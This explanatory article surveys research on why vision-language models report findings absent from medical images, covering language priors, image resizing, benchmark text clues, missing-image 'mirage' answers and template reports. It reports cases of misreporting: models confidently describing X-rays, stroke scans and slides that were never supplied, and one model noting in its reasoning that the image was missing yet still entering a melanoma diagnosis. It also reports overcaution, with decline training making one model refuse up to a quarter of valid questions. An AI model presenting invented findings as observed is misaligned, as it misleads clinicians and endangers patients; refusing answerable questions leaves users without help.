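# Why vision-language models report findings that are not in medical images: language priors, low resolution and weak visual encoders

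## How does a vision-language model turn a scan into a sentence?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. General-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models accept medical images, and developers have built specialised models, such as Google's MedGemma, which draft radiology reports and answer questions about X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. The output usually reads like a radiologist's, but it can include findings that are not in the image. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest radiographs, with three kinds of request for each. The five models that write free text invented or missed at least one finding in 67.1% to 82.3% of their answers. On radiographs with no labelled abnormality, Gemini 3 Flash named an absent one in 89.1% of answers, although one of the three requests invited speculation by asking for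 a differential diagnosis.

### From stored file to visual tokens

A hospital archive stores a frontal chest radiograph as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, usually with many more shades of grey than an ordinary picture file. Most vision-language models cannot read that file directly, so someone converts it first. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) documents the conversion for a collection that many report-writing models train on. The software rescales the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 (8-bit grey levels). It then applies histogram equalisation, which spreads the values so that each level occurs about equally often, and saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG.

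The image then goes through the model's own preprocessing. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma pads and resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels and rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. MedGemma follows the design of Google's general model Gemma 3, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the fixed square input can make small objects disappear.

The resized radiograph then goes through three components:

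- The vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. In MedGemma this is a 400-million-parameter network called SigLIP, which learned its features by matching pictures with their captions.
- The connector converts the features into inputs that the language model can read. On the way, the model pools neighbouring features, so that 4,096 become 256. Each of the 256 results is a visual token and covers a square of about 56 × 56 pixels.
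- The language model receives the visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of the prompt and writes the answer.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemma 3's visual tokens can use information from one another but not from a question that comes after the image. The internal description of the radiograph is therefore the same whether the user then asks about fluid or a broken rib, and rewording the question will not recover a detail that the encoder or the pooling has already lost.

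The model processes a CT scan the same way, slice by slice. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) limits each request to 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens at 256 tokens per slice.

### From visual tokens to words

Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, describe visual tokens as "visual words", since the language model handles them much as it handles text. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. (The entries are often fragments of words, but whole words make the point more simply.) For a report of n words w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole report is the product of these steps:

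p(report | image, prompt) = p(w₁ | image, prompt) × p(w₂ | image, prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | image, prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training uses the same product of word probabilities. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the model is trained to predict each word of the target answer from the image, the question and the preceding words. For a report generator, the target is the reference report written by the radiologist.

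Every factor after the first includes the earlier words because the next word in a sentence depends on them. After "no evidence of pleural", the next word is almost certainly "effusion" (fluid around the lung), whatever the radiograph shows. The image matters for a few choices, such as whether to open the sentence with "no" or "small", but the formula does not require the model to base those choices on the image. If the earlier words already predict the next one well, training has little error left to correct.

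Findings already in the report can influence later ones in the same way. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which often appear together because heart failure causes both. Once a model has written one, the other becomes a likely continuation, even if the image shows no sign of it. They also measured how strongly LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model, attended to its visual tokens while it wrote reports for 100 radiographs. As each report grew, the model attended less to the image and more to the text. They hypothesize that this decline in attention to the image causes the false pairings. However, attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, and *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which changing the attention to the image did not fix the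 reliance on text.

### What counts as a hallucinated finding

Definitions of "hallucination" differ between publications and sometimes contradict each other, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. The most useful distinction is between hallucinated findings, which the output states but the supplied image does not support, and omissions, which are visible in the image but left out or denied in the output.

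Some studies, including Wang and Li's, count both fabrications and omissions as hallucinations. Of the 44,888 errors Wang and Li catalogued, 50.3% were fabrications and 30.2% were omissions, so their overall hallucination rates don't show how often models invent findings. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) keep false findings and omissions separate when they compare automatic scores with radiologists' judgements.

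In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter definition, which they apply to each short clinical statement in an answer. A statement is a visually irrelevant hallucination if a reader could check it against the image and the image either contradicts it or doesn't adequately support it. For example, "the heart is normal in size" contradicts a film that shows an enlarged heart. "Small left effusion" lacks support if the film cuts off the lower left corner of the chest, even though nothing in the film contradicts it. The definition excludes omitted findings and statements that nobody could judge from the image alone, such as a comparison with last week's scan.

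Definitions differ on whether a false denial is a hallucination or an omission. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the model wrote that there was no evidence of a pleural effusion, while the radiologist had reported small effusions on both sides. They label the sentence a hallucination because the model wrote something that the evidence contradicts. Under the broader pair of definitions, it is an omission.

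The same example shows a measurement problem. The radiologist's report places those effusions on the lateral (side-on) radiograph, so the label is fair only if the image the model received showed them too. For the public datasets in their study, Zou and colleagues had two language models compare each answer with the reference text, so although their definition concerned images, in practice they compared texts. This is common. Wang and Li also took their ground truth from labels that software had extracted from reports. Schwartz and colleagues note that such comparisons cannot reveal a finding that both texts omit. A radiologist may also mention things that the supplied image does not show. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) drops the word hallucination for this kind of result and uses the clumsy but accurate term "automated report-label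 discordance" instead.

### The language prior

A language prior is what the model would say from the question and its text training alone, before any evidence from the image. Fang and colleagues measure it by withholding the picture. In their main example, the model has to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text alone suggests volleyball. In the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The strength of the prior is a ratio:

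prior score = p(text-only guess | text) / [p(text-only guess | text) + p(correct word | text)]

A score of 0.9 means that, without the picture, the model rates its own guess nine times as likely as the right word.

Other papers use the term a little differently. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses it for the model's behaviour, specifically how much it relies on memorised text patterns when an image is present. *VTK-Bench* (2026) distinguishes the prior, as stored knowledge, from a bias towards text in the prompt. On its 300 test items, the prior caused more errors than this bias in every model. The distinction matters in radiology because the prompt often includes the reason for the scan. A model that writes "pulmonary oedema" because the request mentioned heart failure has relied too heavily on the prompt, which is a different fault from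 repeating what reports usually say.

Training produces priors because they are often right. Most people, for example, have two separate kidneys. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 models on images of unusual anatomy. When the patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Three medical students averaged 83.0% on the unusual images across the whole benchmark, so the images generally contained the evidence. It is harder to tell whether that evidence reached the models' features, because a model could answer "two" whether its features captured the fusion or missed it.

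### Three routes to a false effusion

In a hypothetical case, a model receives a single frontal chest radiograph of a patient with no pleural fluid. The left costophrenic angle, the corner between the diaphragm and ribs that fluid blunts as it collects, is sharp. The model nevertheless writes, "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior study."

The image features may not contain the evidence for a finding. If a sharp corner and a slightly blunted one look nearly the same after resizing and encoding, the language model has only its prior to rely on, and effusions are common in hospital reports. Pleural effusion was among the findings that Wang and Li's models hallucinated most often. Work on ordinary photographs shows that feature quality can matter on its own. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) swapped the encoder of LLaVA-v1.5-7B and asked the model yes-or-no questions about which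 objects a picture contained. Accuracy was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. The difference is modest, and the objects were much larger and easier to see than a blunted angle.

The evidence may also reach the features without the language model using it. The features may distinguish the sharp corner from a blunted one, but the model has just written "enlarged heart" and adds an effusion because reports often mention the two together. Fang and colleagues report something close to this with photographs. They took cases where Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only guess after receiving the picture, and asked it direct questions about the same scene. It correctly confirmed the activity, such as soccer, in 92.9% of those cases and the people doing it in 87.5%, but it rejected the false alternative (such as "Were the women playing volleyball?") in only 16.1%. This is weaker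 evidence of unused information than the high figures suggest, because the right answer was "yes" to the questions it usually passed and "no" to those it usually failed. A model that tends to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern.

Models learn to write phrases like "unchanged from the prior study" from their training reports. A single radiograph cannot support such a comparison, however good the encoder. Radiologists write these comparisons because they have the earlier films beside them, and *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models that train on the reports without those films learn to repeat the phrases. The developers of MedGemma 1.5 removed mentions of change over time from chest X-ray reports during pretraining.

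Researchers also divide the causes more finely. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures in the encoder, in the connector, in the language model's processing and in the final step from internal features to words. For general images, *ReactBench* (2026) lists biased data, a language model that overpowers a weak encoder, the next-word training objective and attention that fades over long answers. The coarser division into lost evidence, unused evidence and unsupportable wording is useful because each problem has a different remedy. Lost evidence requires more pixels or a better encoder, unused evidence requires a change in how the language model uses its visual tokens, and unsupportable wording requires different training text. A single sentence can need more than one remedy, as the invented example does.

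### How researchers tell the routes apart

An ablation removes one part of a system, or one of its inputs, and measures what changes. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) replaced each picture with a white canvas, kept the question, and discarded every question that any of their four models still answered correctly. A correct answer on a blank image shows that the model can reach it without the picture, by knowledge or luck, but not what the model does when it has the picture.

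An image intervention changes the image in a controlled way and keeps the question the same. The experimenter might substitute another patient's radiograph, paint over a lesion, or, as Zou and colleagues do, blur the region that a phrase refers to and ask again. If the model still reports "left pleural effusion" when the left lung base is blurred, the phrase probably did not depend on that region, although correct statements such as "no focal consolidation" often remain after blurring too.

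A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features while the model itself stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues attached one to every layer of the encoder, connector and language model to measure how well the features at each point separated conditions, such as pneumonia from a normal chest. High accuracy means that the information is present at that point, but it does not show that the language model uses it. Vo and colleagues use degraded images and direct questions to assign each error to a stage, then train probes to predict that stage. They warn against treating these labels as causal ground truth, because an error can have more than one source.

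## How well do models answer when no image is supplied?

Models still answer surprisingly well when the image is left out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions about pictures without attaching any. The models usually described a picture anyway, and they kept most of their usual accuracy on standard tests. The researchers call an answer a mirage when it describes visual details that nobody supplied and expresses no doubt about them. A mirage can be correct, because the wording of a question sometimes reveals the answer.

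### Confident descriptions of missing images

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with ten in each of 20 categories, from X-rays and histology slides to number plates and paintings. Each question presupposes an image ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), and the prompt gave no hint that the image was missing. GPT-5 checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

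The mirage rate averaged above 60% across the categories. It rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which evaluators commonly use with real images. Consumer chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than APIs, but the difference disappeared once the prompt mentioned an attachment.

Some answers read like clinical documents. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report with separate findings and impression sections, and Gemini 3 Pro described a large acute stroke on the left side of the brain. Asked which tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

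The automatic judge may have inflated these rates somewhat. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging instructions on answers to all-black images, with a smaller model as judge. It compared this judge with a second one that also read a description of the answering model's input. Of 136 answers that the second judge classed as acknowledging the problem, the first counted 33 as mirages.

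Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds to get a distribution of diagnoses. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often.

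This result comes close to showing the language prior directly, although the prompt also influenced the result. The prompt said that one image was attached, presented the scan as the user's own and asked for a final diagnosis. People who send a photograph of a mole with that request are usually worried about it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the training data has a similar bias, because images tend to be collected when they show something noteworthy. The test therefore doesn't show that the same model would lean towards disease when drafting routine hospital reports.

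Later models respond differently to nearly the same prompt. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 100 runs per condition and a diagnosis field that the model could leave empty. When given no patient information, Claude never named a disease. GPT-5.4 filled in a diagnosis in 11% of chest X-ray runs and 19% of skin runs, and Gemini did so in about 6% of chest X-ray runs.

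Adding one sentence about the patient's age, sex and race made two of the three models give diagnoses again. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of runs for the chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, and equally often for a Black woman of the same age. Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole", but it declined all 100 times when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion". In 62 of the 94 runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field.

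Vohra cautions that these rates can't be compared with earlier ones because the answer form was fixed, so they don't show that newer models have improved. In these results, though, one word can change a mirage rate from almost 100% to zero. A broader test suggests that models still usually don't mention missing images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 science questions without the accompanying images, and only 9.2% of the answers stated that necessary visual evidence was missing.

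### The mirage score

Benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six of them, with and without the images, and took the ratio of the two results:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

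On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and scored 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, was therefore about 71%.

However, some of the study's figures do not fit its summary. Asadi and colleagues write that, on every benchmark, every model gained less from the images than it had already scored without them. If so, every mirage score should be above 50%. But by their counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.2%) and scored 68.8% with them, which gives a mirage score of 47%. Its mirage score on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of exam-style medical questions, is 49%. The counts come from a later part of the study, so separate runs might explain the mismatch.

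A more general problem is that the ratio gives credit for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, remove the effect by subtracting chance from both accuracies:

blind retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

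Correcting for chance, which is 20% with five options, lowers GPT-5.1's 71% on MicroVQA to 57%. The drop can be much larger. For one small model that Ye and colleagues tested on two general benchmarks, the correction lowered the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on one and from 0.85 to 0.66 on the other.

Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on questions from ten benchmarks, again with and without images. The table gives the average accuracy for the five medical benchmarks.

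| Benchmark | Question format | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (chest radiographs) | Yes/no and open-ended | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | Yes/no and open-ended | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA (chest radiographs) | Multiple choice | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | Multiple choice | 41% | 43% |

Images seemed to add almost nothing on MedXpertQA-MM in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, but by Asadi and colleagues' counts, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on the same benchmark without images and 65.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues let the models reason at length, whereas Ahmed and colleagues capped the output and cut off long answers. Small gains from images can therefore reflect the test conditions as well as the model or the questions.

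### A text-only model on chest X-ray questions

The most widely repeated result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest radiographs. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the questions from radiologists' reports, without access to the radiographs. In their reader study of 200 cases, MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%.

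Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions and answers. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier vision-language models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

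This result is strong evidence against the benchmark but almost no evidence about other models. Qwen2.5-3B was given no images, so its score can't show whether models ignore them. It learned patterns that link the wording of the questions and options to the right answers, and one plausible source of those patterns is the way GPT-4o writes. Even without such training, the models in Ahmed and colleagues' test averaged 61% on ReXVQA without images, compared with 25% for random guessing. The comparison with doctors is also uneven, because the model had trained on 100,000 of the questions with their answers and the residents had not.

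### Answering as if the image were there

Benchmark designers often screen out questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with their usual procedure, which also withholds the image but still asks for an answer based on it. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and better in five.

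One proposed explanation is that the model reasons cautiously from the clues in the question when it guesses, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if the image were present. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers can't assume that a question requires its image just because the model fails to answer it by guessing.

The evidence for two separate modes is weaker. The researchers tested one model and describe their explanation of the mechanism as inference. The added instruction also required a written reason, which alone might have changed the answers. A simpler possible explanation is that an invented description of a slide influences the words that follow it and may bring up associations that help answer the question. A model that has just been told there is no slide would be less likely to write such a description.

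### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that seemed to require an image, replacing each image with the same blank placeholder. Over ten runs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 83.2% to 55.3%. GPT-5-mini fell by 8.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.6 and Gemini 2.0 by 2.4. These three models still scored above 77%, while the average candidate in the full 2024 exam scored 74.8%.

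Felizzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o depends most on the images, but they also note that its score fell largely because it refused to answer. When a blank placeholder replaced an endoscopy picture, for example, it replied that it could not deduce anything from the image. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it doesn't show how well the model reads a real one. A model that ignored every real image would show an even larger drop if it always refused to answer when the image was blank.

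The text of the questions explains some of the high scores. One question described a 73-year-old man with several brown, rough, sharply bordered growths on his trunk, which closely matches the usual description of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. GPT-4o gave the right diagnosis from the text alone. Other questions contained fewer clues. When asked to identify the type of two brain MRI scans, Gemini 2.0 answered correctly with the images. When the images were blank, it described a made-up brightness for the fluid and chose the wrong option. The exam may also have been in the models' training data, but the researchers did not test this.

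### A benchmark with fewer textual clues

In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) tried to remove textual clues from a set of 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain MRI scans. They deleted question templates that almost always had the same answer, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, spread the correct options evenly over the four positions and removed the names of source datasets. Before these changes, the text alone was enough to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, the figure was 44.6%, compared with 39.5% by chance.

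The text-only baseline scores slightly higher on the public test set. It uses no language model, only a simple rule that gives the most common answer for each template.

| Method | Accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.5% |
| Most common answer per template, no image | 49.4% |
| Two clinicians (average, 100-question sample) | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best vision-language model) | 47.5% |
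| Small network trained on the scans | 43.7% |

No vision-language model beat the rule, but some may still have used the scans. The clinicians, a radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident, did no better even though they looked at the scans. Many of the correct answers come from software that measures brain volumes, or from clinical tests whose results nobody can read off a scan by eye. The clinicians averaged 42.1% on those questions and 50.0% on questions that should be answerable from the scan. A model could score in the same range because it ignores the image, cannot make out the evidence, or is asked a question that cannot be answered from the image.

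### What image-blind accuracy can prove

A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it was supplied. For example, if a question describes a patient with fever, a productive cough and crackles at the base of the right lung, the text may be enough for a model to answer "pneumonia" without the radiograph. With the radiograph, it may give the same answer because it recognises the shadow in the lung, just as a doctor might suspect pneumonia before looking and then see it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image to find mirage-like responses, but treats the result only as a proxy because the output alone does not show whether the model used the image.

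The gain in accuracy from adding the image is more informative than the score without it. If accuracy rises from 43.8% to 61.5%, the image changed the answer to at least 17.7% of the questions, apart from random variation between runs. The share may be higher, because some correct answers may have become wrong. If accuracy does not rise, the model may still have processed the image but failed to recognise anything in it.

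*Mirage* itself contains good evidence that models use images. Asadi and colleagues used a procedure called B-Clean to remove every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. That left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. GPT-5.1 had got all 428 wrong without the images, but with them it answered 67.1% correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

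The same procedure gave a very different result on MicroVQA. On the 240 remaining questions, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% with the images, about what guessing among five options would give. The models may have been unable to interpret the microscope images, but B-Clean also selects for questions whose wording points to a wrong answer and questions with faulty answer keys.

B-Clean's count of "compromised" questions can also include questions that models guessed correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would remove about that share of MicroVQA even if the text held no clues. It actually removed 77%. Ahmed and colleagues' larger test used five models and marked 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions as answerable without images, fewer than the 69.9% expected from random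 guessing.

Tests on general images confirm that vision-language models do use the picture, though the same model can depend on it heavily for one question and hardly at all for another. *GeoPID* (2026) divided questions about diagrams by whether the text alone was enough to answer them. Replacing the diagram with a blank image lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points where the text was enough and by 35.4 where the answer depended on the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used a benchmark designed to have few questions that text alone can answer, and reports that scores fell by 34 to 61 points without the image.

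The public response to *Mirage* often went further than the evidence. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the paper "damning" and took the ReXVQA result as a sign that something was "deeply wrong". Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images. Asadi told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, that models are "very good at interpreting images", but also very good at convincing people.

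### Faults in the benchmark and faults in the model

Several faults in a benchmark can raise a model's accuracy when no image is supplied. *MMGist* (2026) distinguishes questions whose wording or options leave only one plausible answer from those that need only general knowledge. Accuracy can also be high because one answer is correct more often than the others. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on chest X-ray questions, but answering "no" every time would score 52.0%.

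Leaked test data is harder to detect. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks, either their general style or particular questions. Asadi and colleagues also named the benchmarks in their prompts for the mirage score, so those scores include any gain from doing so.

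Models invent findings for missing images even when the questions are written to give almost no clue to the answer. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the images falls to the 25% expected by chance on multiple-choice questions and to between 2% and 10% on open-ended ones. Yet the models' answers rarely mention the missing scan and instead name common body regions or plausible diseases. A benchmark's wording can explain why an answer given without an image is right, but not why the model presents it as a finding from the image.

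Ahmed and colleagues trace that behaviour to training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. In the ideal case, a model that ignores the image has a higher training error than one that uses it fully, by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answers can nearly be predicted from the questions alone, this quantity is close to zero and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Textual clues that make a benchmark unreliable can therefore also teach a model to ignore images when they occur in training data. Ordinary training examples also almost never have a missing or mismatched image, so training doesn't teach the model to decline in those cases.

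The researchers tested the second point by training models to answer a question only when shown the correct image and to decline otherwise. They paired each question with its correct image, a black image, an unrelated image and a similar but wrong one, and kept the vision encoder fixed. Across ten base models, mirage rates on the black and wrong images were 45.0% to 88.2% before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after. Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved similar but wrong images.

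The models could thus learn to withhold an answer without any improvement in their encoders. However, the training also made them decline some questions that came with the correct image. Across four training runs, one model declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of such questions.

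## How much of a radiology report can be predicted without the image?

Radiology reports are so repetitive that a model can predict much of a new one from the reports it trained on. Unlike some benchmark questions, a request to write a report often contains no clues about the particular patient, so a model without the image can rely only on the stock sentences in its training reports, their order, and how often each finding appears.

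### Stock sentences and house style

A normal report is mostly a list of things the radiologist did not find. The template for a normal chest X-ray in *Replace and Report* (2023) has 23 sentences of findings on the lungs, heart, soft tissues, bones and aorta, and 15 of them begin with "No". In the Vietnamese reports used in *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (2021), the description of a normal chest X-ray always has four paragraphs, on the chest wall, pleura, lungs and mediastinum (the central part of the chest, which includes the heart). The wording varies so little that the researchers could identify normal reports by searching for exact matches to eight stock phrases.

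Reports in the MIMIC-CXR collection are less uniform. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a method that adds missing statements of normal findings to reports. It changed 58.8% of the reports, most often by adding that the heart size was normal (22.0%) or that the bones showed no abnormality (21.8%). Radiologists often leave such statements out when there is nothing to report. A model trained on these reports therefore has to predict what radiologists choose to mention as well as what the image shows.

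Reporting habits also differ between hospitals. In *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective in Cone Beam CT*, George, Arun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of the 60 most common sentences would appear in each of the reports on 622 three-dimensional jaw scans from four centres. Predictions based only on which centre took the scan had an AUC of 0.718, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.663 for a model that used the image.

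They also scored whole reports, weighting estimated factual agreement at 80% and word overlap at 20%. Choosing sentences by their frequency in the collection, without using the scans, scored 0.358. A neural network they trained on the scans scored 0.340, and a single report, tuned to the scoring formula and used for every patient, scored 0.400. The network had memorised its few hundred training cases, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a jaw scan can reveal, but it does show that sentence frequencies are hard to beat when the training set is small.

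### How a prior outweighs weak visual evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a reader should combine what is usual with what the image shows. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image features are if the finding is present than if it is absent. A ratio of 10 is evidence for the finding, a ratio of 0.8 is slight evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The table gives two hypothetical examples for a model that reports a finding only if its probability is above 50%.

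| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training reports with the finding | 2% | 60% |
| Odds before seeing the image | 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020 | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio from the image | 10 | 0.8 |
| Odds after seeing the image | 0.204 | 1.2 |
| Probability after seeing the image | 17% | 55% |
| What the model writes | Leaves it out | States it |

The model omits the finding that the image supports and reports the one that the image is evidence against. It would report the first only if that finding's likelihood ratio exceeded 49, and omit the second only if its ratio fell below 0.67.

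Always choosing the likelier wording also exaggerates the original imbalance. If 100 radiographs all gave the same weak evidence for the common finding, about 55 of the patients would have it, but the model would state it for all 100, and about 45 of those statements would be hallucinated findings. If another 100 radiographs gave equally weak evidence for the rare finding, about 17 patients would have it, and the model would miss all of them.

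This calculation simplifies how a vision-language model works. The model chooses words one at a time instead of making a yes-or-no decision about each disease, its earlier sentences change the odds for later ones, and some systems sample from the likely words instead of taking the top one. The calculation also doesn't show why the evidence is weak. The likelihood ratio would be just as low if the encoder had lost the detail as if the language model hardly used it.

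If all errors were equally harmful, a model would be right to rely on the prior and leave out a finding with a probability of 17%. But a radiologist who saw a 17% chance of a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) would usually mention it, because missing one can be dangerous. Ordinary next-word training does not weight errors by the harm they could cause.

### Common findings, rare findings and normal films

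Wang and Li found much the same pattern in the 15,408 outputs of their six models. The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%), which were also the three most common findings in the sample. They most often missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), which is a widened central shadow on the film, fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). Only 18 of the 856 radiographs had a labelled fracture, while 275 had an effusion.

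A learned frequency bias would produce these numbers, as Wang and Li suggest, but poor vision might too. Rib fractures and small pneumothoraces are rare, and they are also hard to see because they appear as thin lines on a frontal film. With so few cases, a few wrong labels could also change the omission rates noticeably. To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers would have to change how often a finding appears in the training reports while keeping the test images the same.

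On normal films, meaning those without a labelled abnormality, 51.9% of errors fell into the most dangerous category, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal films. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because a normal film has no labelled finding to miss, and Wang and Li's own example of a dangerous error is an invented pneumothorax on a normal image.

The right answer to the test's yes-or-no questions was always "no" on a normal film, because there was no labelled finding to ask about. Across all the films, "yes" was right 79% of the time, so nearly every abnormal film came with a question whose answer was "yes". A model that usually answers "yes" would therefore fail mainly on normal films. Gemini 3 Flash usually answered "yes", and its rate fell from 89.1% on normal films to between 66.5% and 68.7% on abnormal ones. Qwen2-VL usually answered "no", and its rate rose from 43.4%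 on normal films to between 85.3% and 95.0% on abnormal ones.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) had already linked hallucination to frequency. They measured the precision of their report generator, RadTex, for each finding, meaning the share of its positive statements that were correct. Precision was higher for findings that appeared more often in the training reports, with a correlation of 0.89. They concluded that a better balance of findings in the training data might reduce hallucinations.

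The RadTex paper's own baseline weakens that conclusion, because precision rose with frequency in the same way when each patient was assigned a random report from the training set. A random claim of pleural effusion is right about as often as patients have effusions, so common findings score well even without a model. RadTex's improvement over the random reports is more informative. Its precision was 54.3% for effusion, compared with 34.6% for random reports, and 8.5% for fracture, compared with 1.9%. RadTex had therefore learned something about both findings from the images, but most of the fractures it reported were still wrong.

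### Template collapse in CT reports

A CT scan contains far more data than a radiograph, and there are fewer CT reports to train on. Under these conditions, a model can produce a few stock reports for many different scans. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) coined the term "template collapse" for this in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*. They tested four existing models and their own system, CLarGen, on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with reports.

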